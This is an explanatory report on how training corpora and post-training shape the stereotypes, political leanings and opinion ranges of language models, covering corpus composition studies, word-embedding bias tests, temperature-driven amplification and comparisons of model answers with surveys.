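To set the proportions, Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures, tested them on tasks such as math, code and question answering, and calculated which mixture should perform best. That mixture greatly increased the share of pages about science, mathematics and software. They also repeated pages with high quality scores. In one example, they left out the bottom 40 percent of pages and included the top 5 percent seven times.

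The developers deliberately gave some writers more weight than others because they wanted a capable model, which a representative sample of opinion would not necessarily have produced. The growth in academic text fits the argument in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that training data favors the language of elite groups, who have long controlled what publishers and journals print.

Reddit content returns in a shorter, later stage of Olmo 3's training, as multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote from posts in academically relevant forums. These questions make up 5.9 percent of that stage's 100 billion tokens. They are more likely to preserve a post's facts than its tone.

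### When AI writes the text

Corpora now also contain text that no person wrote. C4 included patents that Google had machine-translated, and chatbots have since made such text far more common. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of the pages in an August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They sampled more than 5 million pages from 2019 onward and corrected for AI detectors' errors. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies that it was around 11 percent when the collection of Dolma 3's web pages ended, though most of that corpus comes from earlier crawls.

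AI text was most common on the least connected sites, at 27.5 percent of pages, and least common on the most connected, at 11.6 percent. Rabbit breeders and roofing contractors, for example, are using AI for more of their writing than large institutions are. This could make the web blander and more polite, the opposite of what Palmer and Schneier fear.

Developers also add AI-generated text on purpose. More than half of the tokens in Olmo 3's later training stage come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. Other models wrote or rewrote most of these sources, and developers use them mainly to teach math, programming and reasoning.

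Researchers worry that rare views will disappear as models train on other models' output. Suppose one document in 1,000 defends an unusual view. A model learns this proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, and its successor trains only on those. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the new documents defends the view, in which case no later model in the chain can recover it. Real models may lose rare material faster because they tend to overproduce common patterns. Researchers call this kind of degradation *model collapse*.

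*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that small languages and marginalized communities would suffer most from AI text in training corpora. They have little human text, so AI text can outweigh it more easily, and collecting more human text is expensive. In one theoretical model the paper discusses, a corpus that is 10 percent synthetic has to be ten times as large as a purely human one to reach the same accuracy. Software that removes AI text could add to the harm if it misclassifies unusual human writing as machine output.

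But their paper bases its argument on earlier theory and experiments, and has no measurements of its own from small languages. They acknowledge that the most dramatic failures often occur when experimenters replace all the human text in each generation, which developers don't do. If a view survives in the human text that developers keep, it can become rarer without vanishing. The evidence is also weakest for the languages that cause the most concern. One of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used caught only 15 percent of the AI text in a test on languages other than English, so they used only the other one for those languages. They found less AI text outside English, but they did not study how it affects models trained on it.

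### How much of the text takes a political side

Ceron and colleagues took random samples from six collections of training data, leaving out code and math, and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Dolma 3, 3.8 percent of documents leaned left and 2.2 percent leaned right. The remaining 94 percent counted as neutral, meaning they had no political content or took no clear side. An analysis of their topics suggested that most had little to do with politics.

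Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by about 1.8 to 1 in Dolma 3 and 2.6 to 1 in the Pile, an older corpus. The true ratios may be higher, because in tests the labeling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. The researchers also counted documents from news outlets with a known slant and again found more from the left, but this check adds little because their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones.

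The topics were mostly ordinary party politics. Left-leaning documents paid more attention to minority rights and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones to taxes and gun laws. Developers' filters seem to have had little effect on the overall political leaning. Ceron and colleagues chose pretraining corpora with little overlap, yet the balance of support on eight policy issues was nearly the same across them, with an average correlation of 0.96. The similarity could come from the web itself or from a preference built into all the filters. The study did not compare the corpora with a survey, so it does not show how far they depart from public opinion.

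Post-training data contained less political content than pretraining data but was more one-sided. About 2.5 percent of its documents took a political side, compared with 5.4 percent in pretraining. In the example dialogues for Olmo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1.

Ceron and colleagues also had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. The models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. This result is weaker than it sounds because each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the corpora are so alike that a model's answers would probably match a corpus it never saw almost as well. Ceron and colleagues caution that changing the data might not change the models' positions proportionally.

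### How much of the text is extreme

Leaning left or right is different from being extreme. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched for extremist text in a random sample of 200,000 documents from the original Dolma. They used three definitions:

- The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights or overturn liberal democracy, or to help others do so.
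- The extremism researcher J.M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another.
- The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid lists typical traits, such as intolerance, rejection of pluralism and readiness to use political violence.

Four language models screened the sample under each definition, and GPT-4o mini rechecked every document they flagged. Under the British definition, each model flagged between 195 and 587 documents, and GPT-4o mini confirmed between 150 and 225 per model, or roughly one in a thousand of the documents sampled. The other definitions gave similar totals after the recheck.

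Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the confirmed texts, ten for each definition. She classified ten as extremist, nine of them right-wing and one left-wing. Two of the right-wing texts called for violence. Six more were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The other 14 included news reports about extremists and political texts whose context she could not determine. If about half of the confirmed documents are extremist or hateful, the rate falls to around one in 2,000. Thirty texts is a small sample, so the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70 percent.

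Nikolaev and Mattheis treat their estimate as a lower bound because they reexamined only the documents that the models flagged, not the nearly 200,000 that the models did not flag. The count therefore omits any extremist text that the models missed, perhaps because it used coded language.

At a rate of one in 2,000, the roughly 5 billion non-code documents in the original Dolma would include 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, there would be 250,000, and a person reading full-time at five minutes each would need more than ten years to finish them. A model could learn from these documents how extremists write and argue, even though they are a tiny part of the corpus. Blocking known extremist sites would not remove them all, because many came from comments on message boards and general information sites.

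By these figures, extreme text does not dominate a whole corpus. Social media changes this only slightly. Reddit supplied 2.9 percent of the original Dolma, and about 0.8 percent of Reddit comments are toxic by the measure in the previous section. If that rate held for Dolma's Reddit text, toxic Reddit comments would make up around 0.02 percent of the corpus.

However, the share of the whole corpus may be the wrong measure, because a model learns about immigration mostly from text about immigration. There is about one extremist or hateful document for every hundred that take a political side. This figure is rough because it combines two studies of different versions of Dolma, but it suggests that extremism is a small minority even of political text.

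People with strong but lawful opinions may have written far more than their share of that political text, as they do on social media, but nobody has measured this for a whole corpus. Ceron and colleagues' labels can't show whether it happened, because they record which side a document takes but not how strongly, and they group centrist documents with non-political texts such as recipes. The evidence that whole corpora skew toward English, professional prose and the political left is much stronger than the evidence that they skew toward extremes.

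## How a model learns associations and can exaggerate them

Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce the proportions of its corpus because of how the training program scores its predictions. At each token, the program calculates a *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.01 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

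Suppose the words "the nurse said that" continue with "she" 70 percent of the time in the corpus and with "he" 30 percent of the time. If the model gives "she" a probability of *q* and "he" the rest, its average loss is:

loss = −0.7 ln(*q*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

This equals 0.69 when *q* is 0.5, 0.61 when it is 0.7 and 0.76 when it is 0.9. It is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.7, the proportion in the corpus. With thousands of possible tokens, the average loss is still lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the corpus. This loss is the sum of the corpus's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is, and the relative entropy, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the corpus's. Training cannot change the corpus's entropy. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

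A model that gave "he" and "she" equal chances would have a higher loss than one that matched their frequencies in the corpus, but so would a model that exaggerated the difference. The training objective therefore explains why models learn stereotypes, but not why their output is sometimes more stereotyped than the corpus.

Most sentences are too rare for a model to learn what follows each one, so it has to generalize from similar text. Resnik gives the example of *Les Misérables*, Victor Hugo's novel about a failed uprising in Paris, and Thermopylae, where a small Greek force faced a huge Persian army. Writers seldom mention the two together but often use the word "outnumbered" about each, which is enough for a model to connect them. A model could connect an ethnic group with crime in the same way, even if few writers stated the connection outright. Removing openly prejudiced documents from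 the training data might therefore leave much of the association in place.

### A model of old newspapers

Copying is easiest to see when the corpus is out of date. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small language models entirely on Polish print from 1800 to 1918. The corpus has about 3.1 billion words, and most of its documents are periodical issues. When given a sentence to finish about the fall of the Berlin Wall, the largest model generated the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and described the union as one between royal houses.

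The models also reproduce the period's antisemitism. Kocur gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" (Galicia was then under Austrian rule). The smaller one produced a stock villain of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population study with made-up numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, within three lines, 82,000 in the whole province.

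That phrase is likely to prompt hostile text, so Kocur also tried 2,577 neutral openings, taken from documents that named no ethnic, national or religious group. The larger model mentioned such a group in 12.4 percent of its continuations. Kocur read 32 of these 320 passages and judged three prejudiced, which implies a rate of about 1 percent across all continuations of the neutral openings. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3 percent. The estimate also depends on who judges the passages. When Kocur had five current language models assess a similar set, the share they classified as prejudiced varied by a factor of six.

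A model can therefore learn a lot of prejudice and rarely show it until the subject comes up. Someone who tested this model only on everyday news items would probably think it fairly harmless.

### The word-association test

Researchers measured learned stereotypes in *word embeddings* before today's chatbots existed. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that occur near it, so words with similar surroundings get similar lists. In 2017, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, applied a psychological test to embeddings made from web text. In the human version, people sort words by pressing keys, and a faster response to a pairing suggests a stronger association. The version for embeddings used the similarity between two words' lists instead of reaction times.

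As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes, each of their ten tests uses four sets of words. In one test, X contains male names, Y female names, A career words and B family words. Each name *w* gets a score:

s(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to A − average similarity of *w* to B

The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the names)

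Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose two male names score 0.2 and 0.1, and two female names score −0.1 and −0.2. The averages differ by 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.16, and d is 1.9, close to its maximum of 2. But d would also be 1.9 if every score were a tenth as large. A large effect size therefore means that the two sets of names have clearly separate scores, even if the gap between them is small.

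The results resembled those from people. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) recounts that career words were closer to male names and family words to female names. According to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022), words such as "brother" and "father" were also closer to science words than their female counterparts. Some associations were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects, and some reflected the actual distribution of men and women across occupations.

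The test has serious weaknesses as a measure of how strong a bias is. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that it systematically overestimates bias, and *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that such studies often use short word lists and no neutral words for comparison. These embeddings also give "nurse" the same list of numbers in every sentence, whereas a language model computes a new one for each context. The 2017 results are good evidence that ordinary text contains stereotypes which a simple statistical method can recover, but weak evidence of what a chatbot will do. Caliskan and colleagues claimed in the title of their 2016 draft that language corpora "necessarily contain human biases", but dropped the word "necessarily" before publication.

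### Resnik's argument from three facts about nurses

Resnik argues that harmful bias is in fact inevitable in today's language models. He develops his nurse example through three statements, all true as generalizations about present-day America:

- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Nurses often wear blue at work.
- Nurses often wear a dress to a formal occasion.

Working in healthcare is part of what the word "nurse" means. Blue clothing is common among nurses but isn't part of the meaning, and hospitals could change it. Still, nobody minds if a visitor uses it to find a nurse. Dresses are also common among nurses, because most nurses are women. If a party guest met a man in a suit and a woman in a dress and thought the woman was more likely to be a nurse, the guest would be relying on a stereotype. Resnik considers this unacceptable in many settings.

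For a model in pretraining, all three are patterns in which words occur together. Learning a pattern lowers the loss to the extent that it helps predict text, regardless of whether people ought to rely on it. Resnik adds that human writing comes from minds that contain prejudice as well as grammar and common sense. A model that predicts this writing well has probably learned some of each, without labels to distinguish them. He thinks this limits what human feedback can achieve, because any later correction has to preserve the useful parts of the mixture.

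He suggests that designers separate a word's stable meaning from whatever happens to accompany it. The stable meaning of "nurse", for example, does not include gender. In Maryland Today's *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems 'Whack-a-Mole'-Style, UMD Researcher Says*, he doubts that developers will make such a fundamental change, given how much money they have put into the current approach.

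But the suggestion would not solve his own example. It would separate healthcare from the other two statements, but blue clothing and dresses are both outside the stable meaning of "nurse", and he wants a system to use one and not the other. Someone still has to decide which generalizations are acceptable. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir reach a similar conclusion in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*. They distinguish a concept's definition from its prototype, the typical example that comes to mind, and argue that changing a model's prototypes requires its designers to make moral choices. Narayanan, who co-wrote the word-association study, said in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that developers should set explicit rules for which biases are acceptable and not try to sanitize the language.

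Resnik also formally defines harmful bias by comparing a system's output when it uses all its input with its output without the information it ought not to use, such as race. His printed formula takes the inverse of this difference, which would assign infinite bias to a system that ignored race completely, but the definition makes sense without the inverse. The definition also weakens his argument, because it concerns what affects a model's output rather than what the model learns, which is the subject of his nurse example. By this definition, a model that had learned every stereotype about an ethnic group would have no harmful bias as long as its outputs never depended on them.

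### Objections and replies

In the comments on *Stochastic parrots extended*, a 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log about a draft of Resnik's paper, a reader asked how an assumption could be inappropriate if the statistics supported it. Resnik replied that even if members of some group defaulted more often on loans, a bank should not refuse an applicant solely for belonging to it, because that would ignore everything else about the applicant. He said he had not finished thinking this through. He explained what is wrong with judging people by their group alone, but not why a bank that considers income, savings and debts shouldn't consider the group as well.

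A model learns how often people write about nurses as women, which can differ a lot from the share of nurses who are women. People mention heads more often than kidneys, as *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* notes, even though kidneys are not rarer than heads. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched the original Dolma corpus for 220 occupations and found only 28 that appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women's share of these mentions was generally lower than their share of the jobs. Even someone who approves of using accurate statistics about groups therefore has reason to distrust the ones a model learns from text.

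A more technical objection is that Resnik has not proved that models fail to encode the distinctions he describes. He admits this but thinks his critics should supply the evidence. He would not accept a model's own answers as evidence, since a model can explain a distinction correctly and still rely on the stereotype. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, suspects that models can tell definitions from statistical generalizations, but he offers no evidence either.

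That doubt has some basis, because the two appear differently in text. People often write about male nurses but hardly ever about nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare, so a model that predicts well has to treat nurses' link to healthcare as much firmer than their link to women. The corpus also contains complaints from female doctors whom patients mistook for nurses, but few similar complaints about associating nurses with blue uniforms. To predict such text, a model has to learn which generalizations people resent.

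But this gives the model no reason to avoid those generalizations. If a novelist assumes that every nurse is a woman, the model achieves the lowest loss on the novel by predicting words that fit that assumption. Resnik is probably wrong that prediction provides no information about which generalizations are objectionable, but his claim is more plausible if he means that prediction provides no incentive to act on that information.

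Several of Resnik's early readers pointed out that people are biased too. He replies that designers can change a model more easily than anyone can change a society, and that people have long experience of human prejudice but little idea what to expect from a model. This is a fair argument for caution, but in making it he also concedes that bias in AI results from design choices, which is a weaker claim than that learning from people makes it unavoidable.

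He was surprised to be challenged for evidence that biased language models harm anybody. When he looked, he found many laboratory tests but hardly any systematic studies of harm in real use. He answers that signs of possible harm are enough to delay a new drug, and that AI deserves similar caution.

Resnik acknowledges that his conclusion depends on how developers train models today. He assumes, for example, that they pretrain on a vast and essentially unsystematic sample of human text. This assumption is already only partly true. Developers of the Olmo 3 models kept about one in 80 web documents and deliberately favored science and software. Selection on this scale can change which stereotypes a model learns, but people who write about science and medicine also mention nurses and may well call them "she".

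### What a few words of context can change

The best reason to doubt that a skewed corpus must produce a skewed model is that the model also learns who writes what, and in which setting. In the hypothetical town that argued over a new road, people with strong views wrote 160 of the 200 posts. A model trained on those posts and given no context would express strong views 80 percent of the time. Now suppose the prompt begins with "I can see both sides", a phrase that people with mild views use nine times as often as people with strong ones. The odds of a mild post were 40 to 160, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by nine gives 9 to 4, so the model would write a mild post 69 percent of the time. Another independent clue of the same strength would raise this to 95 percent.

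On this view, the corpus determines what a model does by default, but the context can easily outweigh it. Kocur's experiments with spelling support this. Polish print before 1918 spelled words like "commission" in two ways, the older *komisya* and the newer *komisja*, which became the standard. After neutral openings, the largest model used the newer form 27 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent in comparable text from the corpus. After four passages that contained only the older form, it used the newer one 3 percent of the time.

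The effect of context is limited, though. Kocur gave the same passages to two modern Polish models that normally used the newer spelling more than 95 percent of the time. One still used the newer spelling 45 percent of the time, and the other 77 percent. A header announcing an extract from a 1905 newspaper made practically no difference. If this holds for opinions as well as spelling, a model will be worse at expressing views that are rare in its corpus, even when the context clearly calls for them. Views that nobody wrote down may be as inaccessible to it as the fall of the Berlin Wall was to the models trained on old newspapers.

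Changing the writer also does nothing about the assumptions that most writers share. The town's angriest resident and its mildest may both write "she" when they mention a nurse. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested successive versions of a small Olmo 3 model by having them write stories about people in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't specify gender. During post-training, the odds that the character was a woman roughly tripled, but carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely.

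Before any post-training, this model made characters women more often than American labor statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers checked. Thaler and colleagues found that an older Olmo model wrote about women too seldom. The difference may come from the corpora or from the prompts. The overall gender balance of a model's characters seems to change more easily than its ranking of occupations from most male to most female.

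Defaults matter because many users give a model little context. Someone who asks for a story about an engineer usually doesn't specify the engineer's gender, and may not notice that the model has supplied one.

### How picking likely words exaggerates a majority

A default can also become more extreme than the corpus, which researchers call *amplification*. One cause is the way that software picks words from a model's probabilities. Under plain sampling, a model that gives "she" a probability of 70 percent writes "she" 70 percent of the time. But developers often want more predictable text, so they lower a setting called the *temperature*, T. The software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

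new probability = *p*^(1/T) / (sum of *p*^(1/T) over all possible tokens)

At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities. Those for "she" and "he" become 0.49 and 0.09, so the share for "she" is now 0.49/0.58, or about 84 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely word.

| "She" in the corpus | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | Always the likeliest word |
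|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% | almost 100% | 100% |

If the training text uses a particular word 55 percent of the time in some context, software that always picks the most likely word will use it every time. A slight skew in the training text can therefore produce a large skew in the output.

Gadhia and colleagues tested four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Their estimates imply that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 multiplied the odds of a female character by roughly two and a half. This fits the arithmetic, since the model already favored women in many of the occupations. However, they estimated one effect across all 15 occupations, so the result does not show whether carpenters became more uniformly male at low temperatures.

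### Measuring amplification

A program that has to choose one answer when it is unsure can exaggerate in the same way. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a system to describe what people were doing in photographs. Men were 33 percent of the cooks in the training pictures but only 16 percent of the cooks the system reported in new ones. (The better-known figures from this study, 33 and 68 percent, are the gaps between women's share and men's.) This could happen if, for example, the cook's gender were unclear in half of the pictures and the system always guessed "woman" for those. Men's share would then fall from 33 to 16.5 percent.

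Cooking was an extreme case; the average amplification across the activities was 5 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues removed about 40 percent of it by requiring the system's answers as a whole to stay close to the proportions in the training data. This required no change to the data and caused almost no loss of accuracy, so this kind of exaggeration is easier to correct than the stereotype it exaggerates.

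In a later study, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) showed that some apparent amplification in image generators comes from an unfair comparison. For 62 occupations, they compared pictures made by Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts, with the pictures it was trained on. Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10 percent of those in the generated ones. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split between men and women than the training pictures.

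The captions explained most of the gap. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected: 68 percent of captions for female mechanics stated it, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" resembles the captions that leave gender out, and in those captions' pictures only 10 percent of engineers were women. The model had matched them exactly. The average amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer:

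| Training pictures and prompts compared | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Only captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many training captions state the person's gender, and the model nearly always follows them. For captions that don't, the figure was 2.05 points. Stable Diffusion seems to have learned its corpus quite accurately, including the tendency of captions to omit gender when it is the expected one. But someone who types a short prompt can still get nine male engineers out of ten. Small changes in wording also had large effects. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work"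 produced mostly women.

In text, Thaler and colleagues found that their older Olmo model was more stereotyped than its corpus. The average distance of an occupation from an even split grew from 0.25 in the corpus to 0.35 in the base model's output, which is like going from a 75–25 split to an 85–15 one. Temperature can't be the main reason, since the result was similar with plain sampling.

Their comparison has a problem similar to the one with the captions. Their prompts, such as "On a typical day, the mechanic", did not mention gender, while many sentences in the corpus do. They also counted individual male and female words in the corpus, but classified each of the model's texts as a whole and discarded any that contained both. Suppose every text mentions two people, each with a 75 percent chance of being a man. If researchers discard the mixed texts, 90 percent of the rest will be all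 male, although the model has exaggerated nothing. The true amplification in text is therefore probably smaller than they reported, but it is hard to say by how much.

Amplification could build up if models learn from other models' output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained a model on generated text and tracked how differently it predicted text about men and women in 14 professions. By the end, the difference was larger than in the original model for eight professions and smaller for six. The biggest increase was for fashion models, from 0.47 to 2.34, but most of it came in the first of six rounds, which raised the difference to 2.03. For nurses, the difference changed direction.

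## Whose opinions models express

If the angriest and most committed writers dominated what models learn, a model asked about gun laws or abortion with no further context would tend to give answers near one end of public opinion. Researchers can check this by asking models questions that pollsters have already asked thousands of people.

Base models are the best test of the corpus, because an assistant that sounds moderate may have learned to do so in post-training.

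### Comparing a model with a survey

The standard method comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the share of Americans who had chosen each answer, both overall and within 60 groups.

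Suppose a survey asks how much people worry about some problem, with these results:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Model | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

To turn the people's answers into the model's, we would have to move 20 percent of them from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", and another 20 percent from "not at all" to "not too much". Each move covers one step, so the total distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Statisticians call this the *Wasserstein distance*. With four answers it can't exceed 3, the distance if everyone had to move from one end to the other. The alignment score is then:

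alignment = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1) = 1 − 0.4/3 = 0.87

A perfect match scores 1, and a model's overall score is its average across all the questions. In this example, the model's average answer matches the people's, and it loses points only because it never picks an answer at either end of the scale. If it always picked "a fair amount", it would score 0.70. A low score can mean that a model's answers lean to one side, that they vary too little, or both.

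Santurkar and colleagues classed four of the nine models as base models. When they sorted Americans into five groups from very conservative to very liberal, all four models' opinions were closest to those of moderates. OpenAI's davinci, for example, scored 0.79 for similarity to moderates and 0.77 for similarity to both the very conservative and the very liberal groups. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about extreme voices.

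These differences are small, and they may arise because a model that can barely interpret a question spreads its probability across the answers, which resembles a group with mixed opinions more than one whose members mostly agree. Newer base models do somewhat better than an even spread. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 59 questions about economics. By Wasserstein distance, the models' answers were closer to people's than an even spread would have been in 20 of 21 comparisons. On a measure that ignores the order of the answers, they were closer in only 11. The models seem to have learned something about public opinion, but they reproduce it roughly.

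Post-training changed whose opinions the models expressed in the 2023 study. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for similarity to liberals, 0.71 for very liberal people and 0.66 for very conservative ones. It was also slightly closer to people with high incomes, while the base models were closer to those with low incomes. On most questions it put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, and it gave President Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Approval of Biden was common among Democrats, but never that close to unanimous. Each of the 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the nine models did.

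This shift was not inevitable. A post-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, stayed closest to moderates.

### How a few raters can outweigh millions of writers

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's newer models best matched the opinions of groups resembling the mostly young, college-educated people OpenAI had hired to rate an earlier model's answers. A small group of raters can have a large effect on the opinions a model expresses. Suppose 40 raters compare two answers about the minimum wage, and 28 prefer the one that favors raising it. A reward model trained on their choices will score that answer higher, and an assistant trained to maximize the score may then give it almost every time, even if the millions of people who wrote its training text were evenly divided. Training on the choices of 40 other raters might have led the assistant to favor the other answer.

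But Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated the answers for its later models. Raters also can't explain every gap in whose opinions the models express. Hardly any of the raters OpenAI described were over 65, and the models' answers represented people over 65 poorly. The base models, which weren't trained on ratings, also represented them poorly, so this gap probably began in the corpus.

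In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) examined seven openly available reward models. She gave each model survey questions, each paired with every possible answer, and converted the model's scores into shares of opinion. The models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but they mostly matched the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched people were from the American South and had less formal education. Groups with more extreme politics were among the worst matched.

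This fits poorly with the theory that educated, liberal raters make models liberal. Yang did most of her tests in 2024 and did not test the models behind the major chatbots, so the theory may still hold for those. Her results show that reward models have opinion skews of their own, but not that they pass on their raters' opinions.

Some reward models also preferred stereotypes. One test item describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The story doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is that we don't know. One of the seven models never preferred "we don't know" answers in the test, and two others tended to choose them. Yang also tried instructing the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, but this had little effect on whose opinions they favored.

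### A narrower range of views

Researchers increasingly use models to simulate survey respondents, which shows how varied the models' answers can be. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared each of their base models with its post-trained version. They prompted both to give free-text answers to interview questions, either as an unspecified American or as a member of a particular group, such as Republicans or Protestants. Another model then sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In all 21 comparisons, the base model's answers were closer to the real distribution of people's answers.

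The post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times more similar to one another, measured by the pairs of words they shared, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to encourage variety. These models also typically doubled, roughly, the differences between groups' answers, while base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their real size.

Yet when the researchers asked models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer, post-trained models were generally more accurate than base models. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on this task, had less than half the error of assuming that every answer is equally popular. An assistant may therefore correctly estimate that a third of Republicans disagree with some policy, but support the policy nearly every time it plays a Republican.

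Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that when the assistant imitates people, it is one character playing another, so everyone it imitates sounds similar. They can't rule out that post-training simply makes all output less varied.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that models also tend to portray groups as outsiders see them. This is plausible because much of the text that mentions a group could come from people outside it. A blind woman who posts a recipe has no reason to mention that she is blind, while somebody writing about blind people has to name the group.

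Attempts to make simulated respondents more accurate can make the flattening worse. If 60 percent of a group supports a policy, a model that predicts support for every member will be correct for 60 percent of individuals. A model that assigns opinions at random in the correct proportions will be correct for only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although it represents the group far better. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports this kind of trade-off.

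Models can also underrepresent minority opinions when they summarize what real people wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarize 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. The participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When software picked out unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap was at most 0.002 for randomly chosen groups of the same size, so chance doesn't explain the larger gaps.

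It is also fairly small, and any short summary must omit some rare opinions. The scores came from an automated judge whose ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.48). But a government consulting the public through such summaries would hear a little less from the people it was already least likely to hear from.

### Posts that change when a model improves them

A model can also introduce a skew when nobody has asked for its opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts about six subjects, including abortion, feminism and climate change, while preserving each writer's voice and meaning. They used classifiers to score how strongly each post favored or opposed its subject before and after the rewrite. They counted only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side, since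 few people would publish a post that contradicted their view.

Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favorable toward every subject except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. The subjects included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so a simple lean to the left can't explain the shift. Part of it may come from a general tendency toward cheerful wording, which would soften complaints about any subject.

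Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that models from different companies shift posts in similar ways because they learned from much of the same web text. But the companies also use similar post-training methods, and all nine models had been post-trained, so the study can't separate the effect of post-training from that of the shared text.

Small shifts could add up if many people accept them. In simulations of a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, 60 percent of whom let a model edit their posts, the long-run change in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the model's initial effect. That figure depends on assumptions about how readily people adopt their contacts' opinions.

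### How developers test for political slant

Developers now publish tests of their own models, and they have a commercial reason to do so. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) describes an executive order by President Trump that requires politically unbiased chatbots from companies that do business with the government.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states the aim that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction". OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. OpenAI found the models close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, and found 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. According to MediaPost, biased responses usually stated a political view as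 the model's own, covered one side more fully, or used language that amplified the user's slant.

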